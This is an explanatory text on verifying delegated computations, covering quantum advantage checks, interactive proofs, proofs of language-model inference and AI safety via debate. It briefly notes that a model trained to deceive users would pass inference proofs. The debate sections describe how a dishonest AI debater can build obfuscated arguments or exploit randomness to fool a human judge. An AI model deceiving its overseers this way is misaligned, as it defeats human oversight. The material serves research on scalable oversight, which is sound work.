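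Recent experiments on superconducting chips score only about 0.001. This makes them easier to imitate, because a classical program only has to match a very noisy device. The noise doesn't make them easier to check, because the score still depends on the ideal probabilities. Hangleiter therefore expects that imitating noisy experiments will usually take less computation than verifying them. Some fast classical programs also get similar scores without properly simulating the circuit. Hangleiter argues that the experiments still meet the usual standards of evidence in physics, where researchers assume that nature isn't trying to deceive them. An interactive proof must be sound without this assumption.

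Google's more recent experiment computes physical quantities instead of samples, so a second quantum computer can repeat the calculation and compare the result. But as *Classical Verification of Quantum Advantage via Clifford Obfuscation* (2026) points out, a classical verifier can't check the result this way at scale. IBM (2026) and the company Algorithmiq took a similar approach when several classical methods gave conflicting predictions for their simulation of a material. They varied the noise, ran the simulation on several processors and found the results were stable. This is evidence against random faults, but an error common to all the processors could also give stable results.

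### Checks that made the circuits easier to simulate

On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) and researchers from the University of Chicago announced a demonstration designed to be hard to simulate but possible to verify. The quantum computer ran a circuit with 70 error-protected qubits and 468 T gates in about 15 minutes. Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, said, "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era."

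The design starts with Clifford gates, which a classical computer can simulate efficiently. Extra qubits detect errors, and the experimenters discard every run with a detected error. They can then measure the fidelity of the remaining runs, which is how close the quantum state is to the intended one, on a scale from 0 to 1. To make the task hard, they measure the qubits in an unusual way or insert T gates where these don't disturb the error checks, so that the fidelity estimate still applies.

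Other researchers soon computed the exact probabilities of the samples from the first circuit with T gates. The experimenters responded with a new 64-qubit circuit, and an earlier 70-qubit circuit without T gates also remained unbeaten. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, then sampled from both on eight graphics processors:

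| | Quantum computer | Eight graphics processors |
|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits, no T gates: time | 1,950 seconds | 1,265 seconds |
| 70 qubits, no T gates: fidelity | about 0.37 | exact, up to rounding |
| 64 qubits, 314 T gates: time | 870 seconds | 864 seconds |
| 64 qubits, 314 T gates: fidelity | at least 0.349 | at least 0.908 |

The experimenters had estimated that the 70-qubit circuit could take a classical computer up to 10²⁵ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ years. Qiu and colleagues noticed that the qubits were so strongly entangled that half of the output bits were fair coin tosses. Once a program has chosen these 35 bits at random, it needs only 2³⁵ amplitudes to generate the other 35, and those amplitudes fit in the memory of two processors. The same method would need 32 times as much memory for 80 qubits and becomes impractical before 90, so classical computers may still be unable to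 simulate somewhat larger circuits of this type.

The error checks made the circuit with T gates easier for the classical program to simulate. T gates can go only where the checks wouldn't detect a certain kind of error, and good checks leave few such places early in the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of 73 layers, and late T gates make simulation only slightly harder. Qiu and colleagues also found counterexamples to a general trade-off between verifiability and hardness of simulation. Future experimenters may therefore be able to avoid the problem by putting more T gates in the early layers.

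Even if nobody could simulate the circuit, the verifier would still have to trust the server. Hangleiter notes that it is very easy to make up samples that pass tests of this kind. To catch a dishonest server, the verifier could hide a secret in the circuit, for example by making one particular string much more likely than the others. A server that can't run the circuit would then have to find that string among 2ⁿ possibilities. In 2009, Michael Bremner and Dan Shepherd proposed a scheme based on a related idea, but other researchers later found a way to extract the secret from the circuit's description. Researchers don't yet know whether a circuit small enough for the next generation of quantum computers can hide such a secret securely.

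## Polynomial-time computations and the overhead of proving them

A classical client can't run a large quantum computation, but in principle it could run any classical polynomial-time program. It may still prefer to delegate the work, because a job that takes a data centre an hour might take a laptop years, and the client wants to check the result in seconds. The honest prover for such a job never needs more than polynomial time, so Bellare and Goldwasser's question, whether an oracle for the language is enough, has a trivial answer here. A more useful measure is the prover overhead, which is the honest prover's total running time divided by the time needed to compute the answer alone. An overhead of 2 turns a one-hour job into two hours, and an overhead of 10,000 turns it into more than a year.

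### Proofs that are cheap for both parties

Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced doubly efficient proofs in 2008. The honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time, which is little more than the time needed to read the input. Soundness still holds against cheating provers with unlimited computing power.

Some of these proofs need no interaction. To show that a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, the prover finds them in about n² steps and tells the verifier where they are. For a million numbers, the prover takes about 10¹² steps and the verifier looks up three entries.

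Proving that a graph contains no triangle (three vertices all joined to one another) is harder than proving that it contains one, just as it is harder to prove a formula unsatisfiable than satisfiable. Oded Goldreich's survey *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* describes a proof that uses the sum-check protocol. Let E(u, v) be 1 if an edge joins u and v, and 0 otherwise. The sum of E(u, v)·E(v, w)·E(u, w) over all triples of vertices is six times the number of triangles, so the prover has to show that the sum is 0. If we number the vertices in binary, E can be written as a polynomial in the binary digits, and the sum-check protocol applies. For 1,024 vertices, the sum has 30 variables and about a billion terms.

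This sum has only n³ terms, compared with 2ⁿ for an unsatisfiable formula, so the prover can compute it in about n³ time, up to logarithmic factors. The verifier's time is close to the number of edges. The best algorithms for finding triangles use fast matrix multiplication and in theory take about n^2.37 steps, so the prover's overhead relative to them grows roughly like n^0.63.

### Checking a circuit one layer at a time

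Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol works for any computation that a circuit with few layers can carry out. We can assume that every gate is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. For inputs a and b, the output is 1 − ab. The prover starts with a claim about the circuit's output, and the protocol turns a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer below it, until only a claim about the input remains, which the verifier can check itself.

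For example, suppose a circuit has the four input bits 1, 1, 0 and 1. One gate combines the first two bits and gives 0, and another combines the last two and gives 1. The output gate combines these results and gives 1. A polynomial for each layer gives the value at every position. The middle layer's polynomial is M(z) = z, since M(0) = 0 and M(1) = 1. The input layer's polynomial is X(a, b) = 1 − a + ab, where a selects a pair of bits and b selects a bit within the pair. The verifier knows X but not M. All calculations are modulo a prime such as 101.

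1. The prover claims that the output is 1 and sends M(z) = z. The verifier checks that 1 − M(0)·M(1) = 1 and picks z = 5 at random. The new claim is that M(5) = 5.
2. M(5) is a weighted sum of the two gates' values, with weight −4 for gate 0 and weight 5 for gate 1. These weights are the values of 9a − 4 at a = 0 and a = 1. The claim therefore means that (9a − 4)(1 − X(a, 0)·X(a, 1)), added up over a = 0 and a = 1, equals 5.
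3. The prover sends this expression as a polynomial, 9a² − 4a. Its values at 0 and 1 are 0 and 5, which add up to 5. The verifier picks a = 3, where the polynomial equals 69.
4. The prover sends X(3, b) = 3b − 2, which is −2 at b = 0 and 1 at b = 1. The verifier calculates (9·3 − 4)(1 − (−2)·1) = 69, as claimed, and picks b = 2. The new claim is that X(3, 2) = 4.
5. The verifier works out X(3, 2) from the input bits, gets 1 − 3 + 6 = 4, and accepts.

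In a large circuit the prover can't send the polynomial for a whole layer, and doesn't have to. Each gate takes its inputs from two gates below it, so the sum-check protocol for one layer ends with claims about the value of the next layer's polynomial at two points. The parties merge these claims as in the protocol for the permanent. The prover sends the polynomial's values along the line through the two points, and the verifier keeps a claim about its value at one random point on that line, as in steps 1 and 4.

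The example also has unusually simple wiring. In general, the sum includes a wiring polynomial that records which gates feed which. A layer with k gates has k³ possible combinations of gates, too many for the verifier to go through. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum had the prover supply the wiring polynomial's value and prove it in a separate protocol. Goldreich's version applies the main protocol to a universal circuit, which first builds the original circuit and then simulates it. The universal circuit has about log n times as many layers, but its wiring is regular enough for the verifier to evaluate the polynomial quickly.

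For an input of n bits and a circuit with d layers, the verifier's time is proportional to n + d, up to logarithmic factors. The number of gates hardly affects it. Suppose a circuit with regular wiring has 1,000 layers of a billion gates each. Identifying a gate takes 30 bits, so each layer needs about 90 sum-check rounds and one more round for the line. The whole circuit needs about 91,000 rounds. If the prime is near 2⁶¹ and no polynomial has a degree above 100, a cheating prover succeeds with probability below 10⁻¹¹.

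The original analysis showed only that the prover's time is polynomial in S, the number of gates in the circuit. Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler reduced it to a constant times S log S, and Thaler later reduced it to a constant times S for circuits with regular wiring. For these circuits, proving takes at most a constant factor longer than evaluating the circuit, whatever its size.

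### Multiplying matrices with almost no overhead

There may be a faster way to get the answer than evaluating a circuit gate by gate. In *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013), Thaler gives a protocol for multiplying two n × n matrices in which the prover can use any multiplication algorithm. If that algorithm takes time T(n), the honest prover takes T(n) plus a constant times n².

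For n = 1,000, the schoolbook method takes 10⁹ multiplications, while n² is 10⁶. Even if the constant were 20, proving the result would add only about 2% to the work. A faster algorithm can lower the total without changing the additional work for the proof. Strassen's method, for example, needs about 280 million multiplications for n = 1,024.

To see why the additional work is so small, take the matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If we number rows and columns 0 and 1, the entries are the values of three polynomials:

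- A(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k
- B(k, j) = 5 + 2k + j
- C(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij

The verifier picks a random point, say i = 2 and j = 3, where C equals 100. If C is the correct product, A(2, 0)·B(0, 3) + A(2, 1)·B(1, 3) must also equal 100, and indeed 5·8 + 6·10 = 100. The prover shows this with the sum-check protocol by sending (5 + k)(8 + 2k). The verifier checks that the values at k = 0 and k = 1 add up to 100, picks k = 4, and compares the polynomial's value there, 144, with A(2, 4)·B(4, 3) = 9·16. (The modulus has to be a larger prime this time, such as 1,009.)

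Once the verifier has fixed i and j, the prover needs only one combined row of A and one combined column of B. Computing each one takes about n² multiplications, and the sum-check protocol then runs over n products. The prover does not have to redo the n³ multiplications of the schoolbook method. As in the sum-check protocol, a check at a random point is very likely to detect even a single wrong entry.

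A verifier that holds all three matrices can check A·B = C without a prover. It can use Rūsiņš Freivalds's method, which multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results, using about 3n² multiplications. Thaler's protocol is more useful when C is an intermediate result that the verifier never receives, because a claim about C at a single point is then enough.

Counting triangles is an example. If A is the table of edges in a graph, the entry of A·A for two vertices is the number of neighbours they have in common. The graph has no triangles exactly when these entries add up to 0 over all joined pairs. The prover can run the sum-check protocol over the n² pairs, which leaves a claim about A·A at one random point. It can then prove that claim with the matrix protocol. This removes the overhead of n^0.63, since the prover's total time is the time to multiply two matrices by the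 fastest available method plus a constant times n², up to logarithmic factors.

The matrix protocol also needs little more memory than the multiplication itself. A prover for a general circuit may have to store the value of every gate. For the schoolbook method at n = 1,000, that means at least a billion values, while the three matrices have only three million entries in total. Thaler predicted that as implementations became faster, provers would run out of memory long before they ran out of time.

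### Long computations with little memory

When every step of a program depends on the one before, a circuit for it has about as many layers as the program has steps. The layered protocol then takes the verifier at least as long as running the program. In 2016 Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum found a doubly efficient proof that works for such programs if they use little memory.

The prover divides the computation into k equal parts and sends the verifier the contents of memory at each cut. The claim that the program gets from start to finish in t steps becomes k claims that it gets from one cut to the next in t/k steps. Checking these claims one by one would take no less work than checking the original claim, so the verifier has to check them together with much less work.

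The method uses probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs), long strings that a verifier can test by reading a few randomly chosen bits, because the encoding spreads any error over much of the string. Goldreich explains the method for claims that each have exactly one valid proof. Given 10,000 such claims, the prover writes their PCPs as the rows of a table.

1. For each column of the table, the prover sends a checksum that is much shorter than the column. The checksum has the property that among all columns within 100 changes of a given one, at most one has that checksum.
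2. The verifier picks the few positions that it would read in a samplable proof, and the prover sends those columns in full. The verifier compares them with the checksums and tests every claim using the bits in its row.
3. The verifier picks 500 random rows, and the prover sends them in full. The verifier checks that each is a valid proof and agrees with the columns it has received.

Suppose one of the claims is false. If a column that the prover sends in step 2 differs from the correct one in more than 100 places, then with probability above 99% at least one of the 500 random rows contains such a place, and that row fails the check because it differs from the only valid proof. If each column differs in at most 100 places, the checksum fixed the columns before the prover learned which ones the verifier would pick. The false claim's row is then a fixed string, and the samplable test is likely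 to reject it.

Each column would take 10,000 bits to send in full. Ignoring constant factors, the checksum takes about 1,300 bits, and the 500 rows add 500 more. The saving grows with the number of claims, and Reingold and his co-authors increase it further by applying the method to itself. The proof of each intermediate claim is then a conversation instead of a fixed string, and the protocol has to ensure that there is only one correct way to conduct it.

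For a program that uses s bits of memory on an input of n bits, the verifier's time is about n + s²·n^δ, where δ is any fixed positive number. The program must use fewer than √n bits of memory, not counting the input, which it can only read. For a million-bit input, that is fewer than 1,000 bits. If the program uses 500 bits and δ is 0.1, the second term is about a million steps, roughly as many as it takes to read the input.

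The honest prover's time can be close to the program's running time, T, but this takes many rounds. *Design Methodologies for Interactive Proof Systems* (Ben Yaacov, Goldreich and Rothblum, 2026) gives the prover's time as T^(1+O(µ)) multiplied by a polynomial in s, where µ is a small constant. The number of rounds is µ^(−O(1/µ)). Even if the hidden constant in that exponent were 1, µ = 0.1 would mean ten billion rounds. Theorists call this number constant because it doesn't grow with the input, but nobody could run such a protocol. Goldreich lists two open questions: reducing the number of rounds and replacing s² by s in the verifier's time. According to *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025), nobody had improved on the result in nearly ten years.

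Every polynomial-time language can have a doubly efficient proof only if every such language can be decided in nearly linear memory. The verifier runs in nearly linear time, so its conversation with the prover is at most nearly linear in length. An exhaustive search through all possible conversations can therefore decide the language in nearly linear memory, though it may take exponential time. If some polynomial-time language needs n² bits of memory, it has no doubly efficient proof, however powerful the honest prover is.

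### Reading only a few bits of the conversation

Ben Yaacov and colleagues also reduce how much of the conversation the verifier has to read. They show that every language in uniform NC has a doubly efficient proof in which the verifier reads only a constant number of the bits it receives. Uniform NC is the class of languages decided by polynomial-size circuits that follow a simple construction rule and have at most a fixed power of log n layers. Gal Arnon, Alessandro Chiesa and Eylon Yogev had conjectured the result in 2022.

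In the layered protocol, the prover could cheat in any round that the verifier skips. Ben Yaacov and colleagues therefore spread the protocol over more time slots than it has rounds. In the simplest version, with 10 rounds and 30 slots for example, the parties run one copy of the protocol for every way of choosing 10 slots. At the end, the prover sends a transcript of all the copies, and the verifier compares it with what the prover sent in one random slot.

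If the transcript is correct for fewer than 10 slots, the verifier finds a discrepancy with probability at least 70%. If it is correct for 10 or more, the parties ran one of the copies as the transcript describes, so the soundness of the original protocol applies to that copy.

There are about 30 million ways to choose 10 slots from 30. Ben Yaacov and colleagues avoid running that many copies by merging those that have reached the same stage, much as the layered protocol merges claims about two points on a line. About 30 copies are then enough. The honest prover still runs in polynomial time, but the result reduces only the amount of reading and doesn't bring the overhead any closer to a constant factor.

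### Hashing a proof that is too long to send

Samplable proofs exist for every polynomial-time computation, however much memory it uses. But the verifier can't ask the prover for just the bits it wants to read, because a cheating prover could make up each answer after seeing the question. Receiving the whole proof would prevent this but would take longer than running the program.

In 1992 Joe Kilian found a way to make the prover commit to one string without sending it. His method uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, and assumes that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash.

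1. The prover runs the computation, records every step and encodes the record as a samplable proof.
2. It divides the proof into pieces and hashes neighbouring pieces together in pairs. It then hashes the results in pairs, and so on, until a single hash is left. It sends this hash, the root, to the verifier.
3. The verifier picks random positions in the proof.
4. The prover sends the pieces at those positions, each with the hashes needed to recompute the root. The verifier recomputes it and then runs the samplable test on the pieces.

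A proof with 2⁴⁰ pieces of 256 bits each takes up about 35 terabytes. With 256-bit hashes, opening one piece takes 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes, so 1,000 openings take about 1.3 megabytes. Cryptographers call such arguments succinct because the messages are much shorter than the record of the computation.

Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, removes the interaction. The prover computes the verifier's random choices by hashing the root, so it can't choose them freely and can send the whole argument in one message. A cheating prover can try different roots until one leads to convenient positions. If each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, this takes about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts on average. Micali's proof treats the hash function as a random function. Real hash functions only approximate one, so using them requires a further assumption.

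In an argument, unlike in an interactive proof, convincing proofs of false statements exist, but finding them takes too much computation. A prover that could find two pieces with the same hash could open a position as either one, depending on the question. Micali suggests making the hashes long enough that finding such a pair takes far more work than the honest prover does. Goldreich points out that if any argument isn't also a proof, then BPP differs from PSPACE, which nobody has proved.

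Micali notes that, with the weaker guarantee, a polynomial-time verifier can check any exponential-time computation, whereas ordinary interactive proofs cover only PSPACE. A prover with limited power can prove more than an unlimited one because cheating provers are limited too, which leaves the verifier with less to guard against.

### What the honest prover pays in an argument

In Micali's system, the honest prover's running time is polynomial in the chosen program's running time on the given input, the length of the input and a security parameter. This guarantee holds for every program and is close to the requirement for solver-competitive proofs. Micali considers it a better measure than Bellare and Goldwasser's, which ignores how hard it is to answer the prover's oracle queries. Micali warns that without such a guarantee, someone might become convinced that a statement is true after a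 few months of work, yet fail to find an explanation that a verifier could follow even after a lifetime.

Most of the gaps between deciding and proving in earlier cases therefore disappear if the verifier accepts an argument. To prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, the prover can run any correct solver and prove that the solver returned "unsatisfiable", instead of counting satisfying assignments. To prove that x is a square modulo N, it can do the same with any program that decides squareness, even one that never finds a square root.

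The verifier then has to trust the program, since the argument proves only that the program gave this answer. If a bug makes a SAT solver give a wrong answer, the argument will still be valid. It is safer to have the solver write a certificate and to prove that a short certificate checker accepted it, because the verifier then has to trust only the checker's code.

Such generality usually means a higher overhead than in the layered protocol, because the prover has to encode and commit to a record of the whole computation.

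### Proving what a neural network computed

Running a trained neural network on an input, known as inference, consists mostly of matrix multiplications. Thaler's prover has almost no overhead for these, but measurements show that proving inference still takes far more computation than inference itself.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports measurements of zkLLM, a program that proves language model inference. The "zk" stands for zero knowledge, meaning the proof reveals nothing about the network's weights beyond the truth of the claim. On Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one complete inference. The proof was 183 kilobytes long, and verifying it took 2.36 seconds.

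We can estimate the overhead by counting operations. For each token (a word or part of a word), plain inference takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, so this model needs about 14 billion operations per token. A processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would handle an input of 500 tokens in 0.07 seconds and one of 2,000 tokens in 0.28 seconds, so 388.3 seconds is about 1,400 to 5,500 times as long as plain inference. This ratio is a rough estimate, not a measurement, and different hardware could change it considerably.

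The prover is slower than the matrix example suggests, partly because it has to calculate exactly, modulo a large prime, whereas graphics processors are extremely fast at multiplying low-precision numbers. Between the multiplications, networks also apply functions that aren't low-degree polynomials. Proof systems often handle these with lookup tables, and the prover has to show that every value it used appears in the right table.

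These lookup tables take up a lot of memory. *NanoZK* (2026) measured the memory needed to prove one multilayer perceptron, a standard building block of language models. It rose from 8.2 gigabytes at a width of 64 to 31.8 gigabytes at a width of 2,048. In a typical design, the weights of a perceptron of that larger width take up about 67 megabytes at 16 bits each. Memory grew less than fourfold while the width grew 32-fold, because memory depends more on the size of the lookup table than on the width. Verifying a proof with the larger of the two table sizes took 21.8 milliseconds.

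Commitments add to the prover's work. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about training, distinguishes between the weights and the activations, the intermediate values the network computes. A company can commit to the weights once, when it publishes the model, and reuse that commitment for every later check. The activations change with each input, so the prover has to commit to them each time.

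Proving one training step takes about as long as zkLLM's proof of inference. *VeriLoRA* (2025) tested this for fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. For a single training example, the proof covered running the network, computing the corrections and updating the matrices. Generating the proof took 121.93 seconds for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 249.38 seconds for OPT-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. Peak memory stayed below 80 gigabytes, so the prover could run on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

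We can't reliably rank these systems by their times because they prove different things under varying conditions. *zkLLMPoT* reports that the same configuration ran up to 70 times slower when other users shared the graphics processor.

### A faster check with a weaker guarantee

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* also proposes a much faster protocol. The prover commits to the activations with a hash tree, as in Kilian's method, then opens the values on a path through the network so the verifier can recompute them.

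| | zkLLM | Faster protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's additional work | 388.3 seconds | 5.8 milliseconds to commit, 0.007 milliseconds per opening |
| Data for the verifier | 183 kilobytes | about 3.4 megabytes |
| Verification | 2.36 seconds | 12.44 milliseconds |

The client holds only a commitment to the model, so the prover also has to send the weights along the path, which roughly doubles the amount of data. The client therefore sees some of the weights, whereas zkLLM keeps them secret.

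The protocol is fast because the prover doesn't turn the record into a samplable proof. One wrong step affects much of a samplable proof, but it may affect only a single entry in a plain record. If one of a million independent entries is wrong and the verifier checks 100 at random, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the error. The check can still catch a server that replaces the whole model with one that needs less computation, since almost every activation would then be wrong. It is much less reliable against a server that changes a few carefully chosen values.

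### What a proof of inference establishes

A proof of inference shows that a network with the committed weights produces a particular output from a particular input. This prevents a company from charging for a large model while running a small one. If an auditor has tested a model and recorded its commitment, a client can also confirm that the answer came from the model the auditor tested.

The proof covers the exact computation that the prover encoded. Proof systems generally replace a network's floating-point numbers with whole numbers that stand for rounded fractions. If a company serves customers with the original network but proves statements about the rounded one, the two networks may occasionally give different answers.

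The proof shows only that the committed model produced the output, not that the output is true or safe. If a language model answers that 91 is prime, that answer can still have a valid proof. A model trained to deceive its users would pass the same check. To find the mistake about 91, the client needs evidence about the number itself, such as its factors 7 and 13, and multiplying these takes far less work than verifying the inference.

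## Debate between two AI systems

Multiplying 7 by 13 shows that 91 is not prime, but many questions people ask AI systems have no such witness. Suppose a system drafts a long contract and claims that every clause protects the buyer. No program defines what protecting the buyer means, so a verifier can only ask people about particular clauses, which in effect makes human judgement an oracle. The sum-check protocol needs a formula or circuit that it can turn into a polynomial, so it doesn't work with arbitrary oracles. Chen and colleagues explain that researchers therefore added a second prover, who argues against the first.

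### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob, with a human judge. Alice and Bob each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and that debater wins.

In one example from "AI safety via debate", the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the point that the other will find hardest to answer, rather than listing everything that matters about the two places, so the debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments.

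The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

"AI safety via debate" examines what debate can achieve in principle by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are actually 25. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, for instance 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The count for the lower half is correct, so Bob points to the upper half. Alice splits it into 6 primes from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99, and Bob points to the range from 75 to 99, where the only primes are 79, 83, 89 and 97. After at most seven splits, a single number is left. The judge only has to check Alice's additions and test that number.

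The same halving method works for any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. With optimal play, debate before a polynomial-time judge can therefore decide every problem in PSPACE. Although the judge does little work, the honest debater may have to do a great deal. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ takes about 2⁵⁰ steps, or 10¹⁵, and Bob needs exact counts for one range after another.

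### Why knowing the answer may not be enough to win

Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether there is an x such that for every y there is a z that satisfies

(x or not y) and (x or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (not x or not y or z).

Alice claims that there is an x such that, for every y, some z makes the formula true. She chooses x, Bob chooses y, and then Alice chooses z. The judge substitutes the three values into the formula, and Alice wins if it is true.

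| Alice's x | Bob's y | Result if z = 0 | Result if z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| 0 | 1 | Bob wins | Bob wins |
| 1 | 0 | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| 1 | 1 | Bob wins | Alice wins |

Alice is right, and she can win by choosing x = 1 and then copying Bob's y. But if she starts with x = 0, Bob chooses y = 1 and she loses. She can know that the statement is true without knowing which x to choose. She has to look ahead, which is easy with eight possible endings. A game of 100 moves has 2¹⁰⁰ endings, and every known method takes exponential time on the hardest games of this kind.

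Alice could win with an oracle for true quantified formulas. Before each of her moves, she would ask it whether the statement stays true if she sets the next variable to 0. The power to decide the whole language is therefore enough, as it is for the single-prover proof. But Alice would need answers about every position the debate reaches, and she may know the answer only for the starting position.

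Debate also has a lower bound similar to the one on the honest prover's power. Anyone with programs for both honest debaters can decide the question by having them debate each other and seeing who wins, because the side with the right answer wins against every opponent. The debaters and the judge together therefore can't use much less computation than deciding the question requires.

Irving and colleagues tested a small version of the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only the pixels the debaters revealed. Both debaters saw the whole image, and the honest one knew the correct digit. Even so, each debater simulated 10,000 continuations before every move, with full access to the judge. When the debaters revealed six pixels in total and the liar had to choose a false digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the games. By comparison, the judge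 recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the liar could change its claim during the game, the honest side won only 74.4%.

A system may therefore need more capacity to defend an answer than to find it. Irving and colleagues worry that systems trained by debate would then be weaker than others, and developers would be less likely to use them. They reply that looking for counterarguments may be a good way to reach an answer, and that people may not want to rely on answers that a system can't explain. They also note that the debate is needed only in training, and that afterwards the system can give its answer without one.

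### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the honest opponent couldn't locate, even though both knew the conclusion was false. Researchers now call this an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that this number, N, is prime. A composite number always has a factor no larger than its square root, so she can split her claim into two:

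1. N has no factor from 2 to X.
2. N has no factor from X + 1 to the square root of N.

Bob can quickly show that N is composite with a test based on Fermat's little theorem, without finding its factors. He then knows that one of Alice's claims is false, but not which one. When N = 91 and X = 5, he can find out by trying the few possible factors until he reaches 7. For RSA-2048, identifying the false claim in every round would amount to a binary search for the smaller factor, so if Bob could always do this, he could factor N in about a thousand rounds.

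If Bob has to guess, and Alice chooses X so that each half is equally likely to contain the factor, his chance of following the false claim for 20 rounds is about one in a million. Otherwise the debate reaches a true claim and Alice wins. Alice doesn't need to know the factors either, so her strategy takes very little computation.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular argument to fool a judge. Bob can give a short proof that his test is correct, and the judge can check every step of it. But for many questions the honest argument is also long, and an error in any step could undermine it. Alice can then say that Bob's argument contains a mistake somewhere, just as he says about hers. Checking some of the steps may not show the judge which argument is honest, because almost every step in the dishonest one is correct too.

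They also give a general way to argue for a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that seems equally likely to be true or false, and claims both A and "A implies F". If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is. She can split each claim again. To defend A, she picks another uncertain statement B and claims both "B implies A" and "(B implies A) implies A". If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. After 20 rounds of splitting there are 1,048,576 claims, only one of which is false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random finds the false one with probability below 1 in 10,000.

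Another reader suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the argument is of this kind. Barnes replied that the reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend. For example, a physicist may sense from experience that an approach will get messy but be unable to justify this step by step to a layperson.

Someone else suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start and then quote from each other's. This works only for arguments short enough to write out, so polynomial-time debaters would cover only MA, a version of NP in which the verifier may use randomness, rather than all of PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many flaws.

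### Writing out the whole computation

Complexity theorists had studied competing provers long before AI debate. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) describes protocols in which one prover claims that a circuit outputs 0, the other claims that it outputs 1, and one of them is honest. The verifier knows the circuit but not its input, and can evaluate a polynomial that encodes the input at only one random point. For a circuit with d layers, a protocol with r rounds needs d^(1/r) bits of communication, up to a factor that is a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. Ignoring that factor, a circuit with 1,000 layers needs a total of about 1,000 bits with one round and 10 with three.

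Kol and Raz's verifier needs an explicit circuit, and human judgement doesn't come as one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, treat it as an oracle instead. They assume a fixed procedure, such as written instructions for reviewing a contract, that takes T steps, and in some of these steps it asks a person a question. Their simplest protocol works as follows:

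1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step, including the answers she expects people to give.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step using the earlier results it depends on, and asks a person if the step calls for human judgement.

Suppose the procedure checks whether each of 10,000 clauses protects the buyer and keeps a running count of those that don't. If Alice lists clause 7,312 as good and Bob disagrees, the judge shows a person that clause. If Bob says she miscounted, the judge only has to redo one addition.

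An honest Bob always finds an error if Alice's final answer is wrong. He carries out the procedure himself and finds the first step where his result differs from hers. Their earlier results agree, so Alice's result at that step can't follow from them. If Alice is honest, every step Bob could pick passes the check. The protocol therefore works even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

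Each honest debater carries out the procedure once, which takes time proportional to T log T. The judge needs at most one human answer, however large T is. Obfuscation doesn't help Alice, because she has to write out all the steps and Bob can check them in about the same time. To prove this way that RSA-2048 has no factor up to its square root, she would have to write about 10³⁰⁸ lines.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol for procedures that use little memory. Alice states the contents of memory halfway through, Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. A procedure of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. For a procedure that takes T steps and uses S bits of memory, the judge's time is proportional to S log T. The best single-prover proof takes time that grows like S², and it doesn't work with arbitrary oracles.

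### When people disagree

Human answers vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to an oracle that answers at random. Irving and colleagues had noticed that a dishonest debater could exploit randomness in a simulation by choosing outcomes that are each plausible but together extremely unlikely. In the new protocol, the debaters draw the outcomes jointly.

Suppose Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out any with clear flaws. She estimates that 75% of people would find a flaw in a certain study. Separate copies of Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1, add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. If they pick 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3, which is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed. The result is random as long as at least one of them picks honestly. If Bob thinks 75% is wrong, he stops the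 debate, and the judge asks many people about that study.

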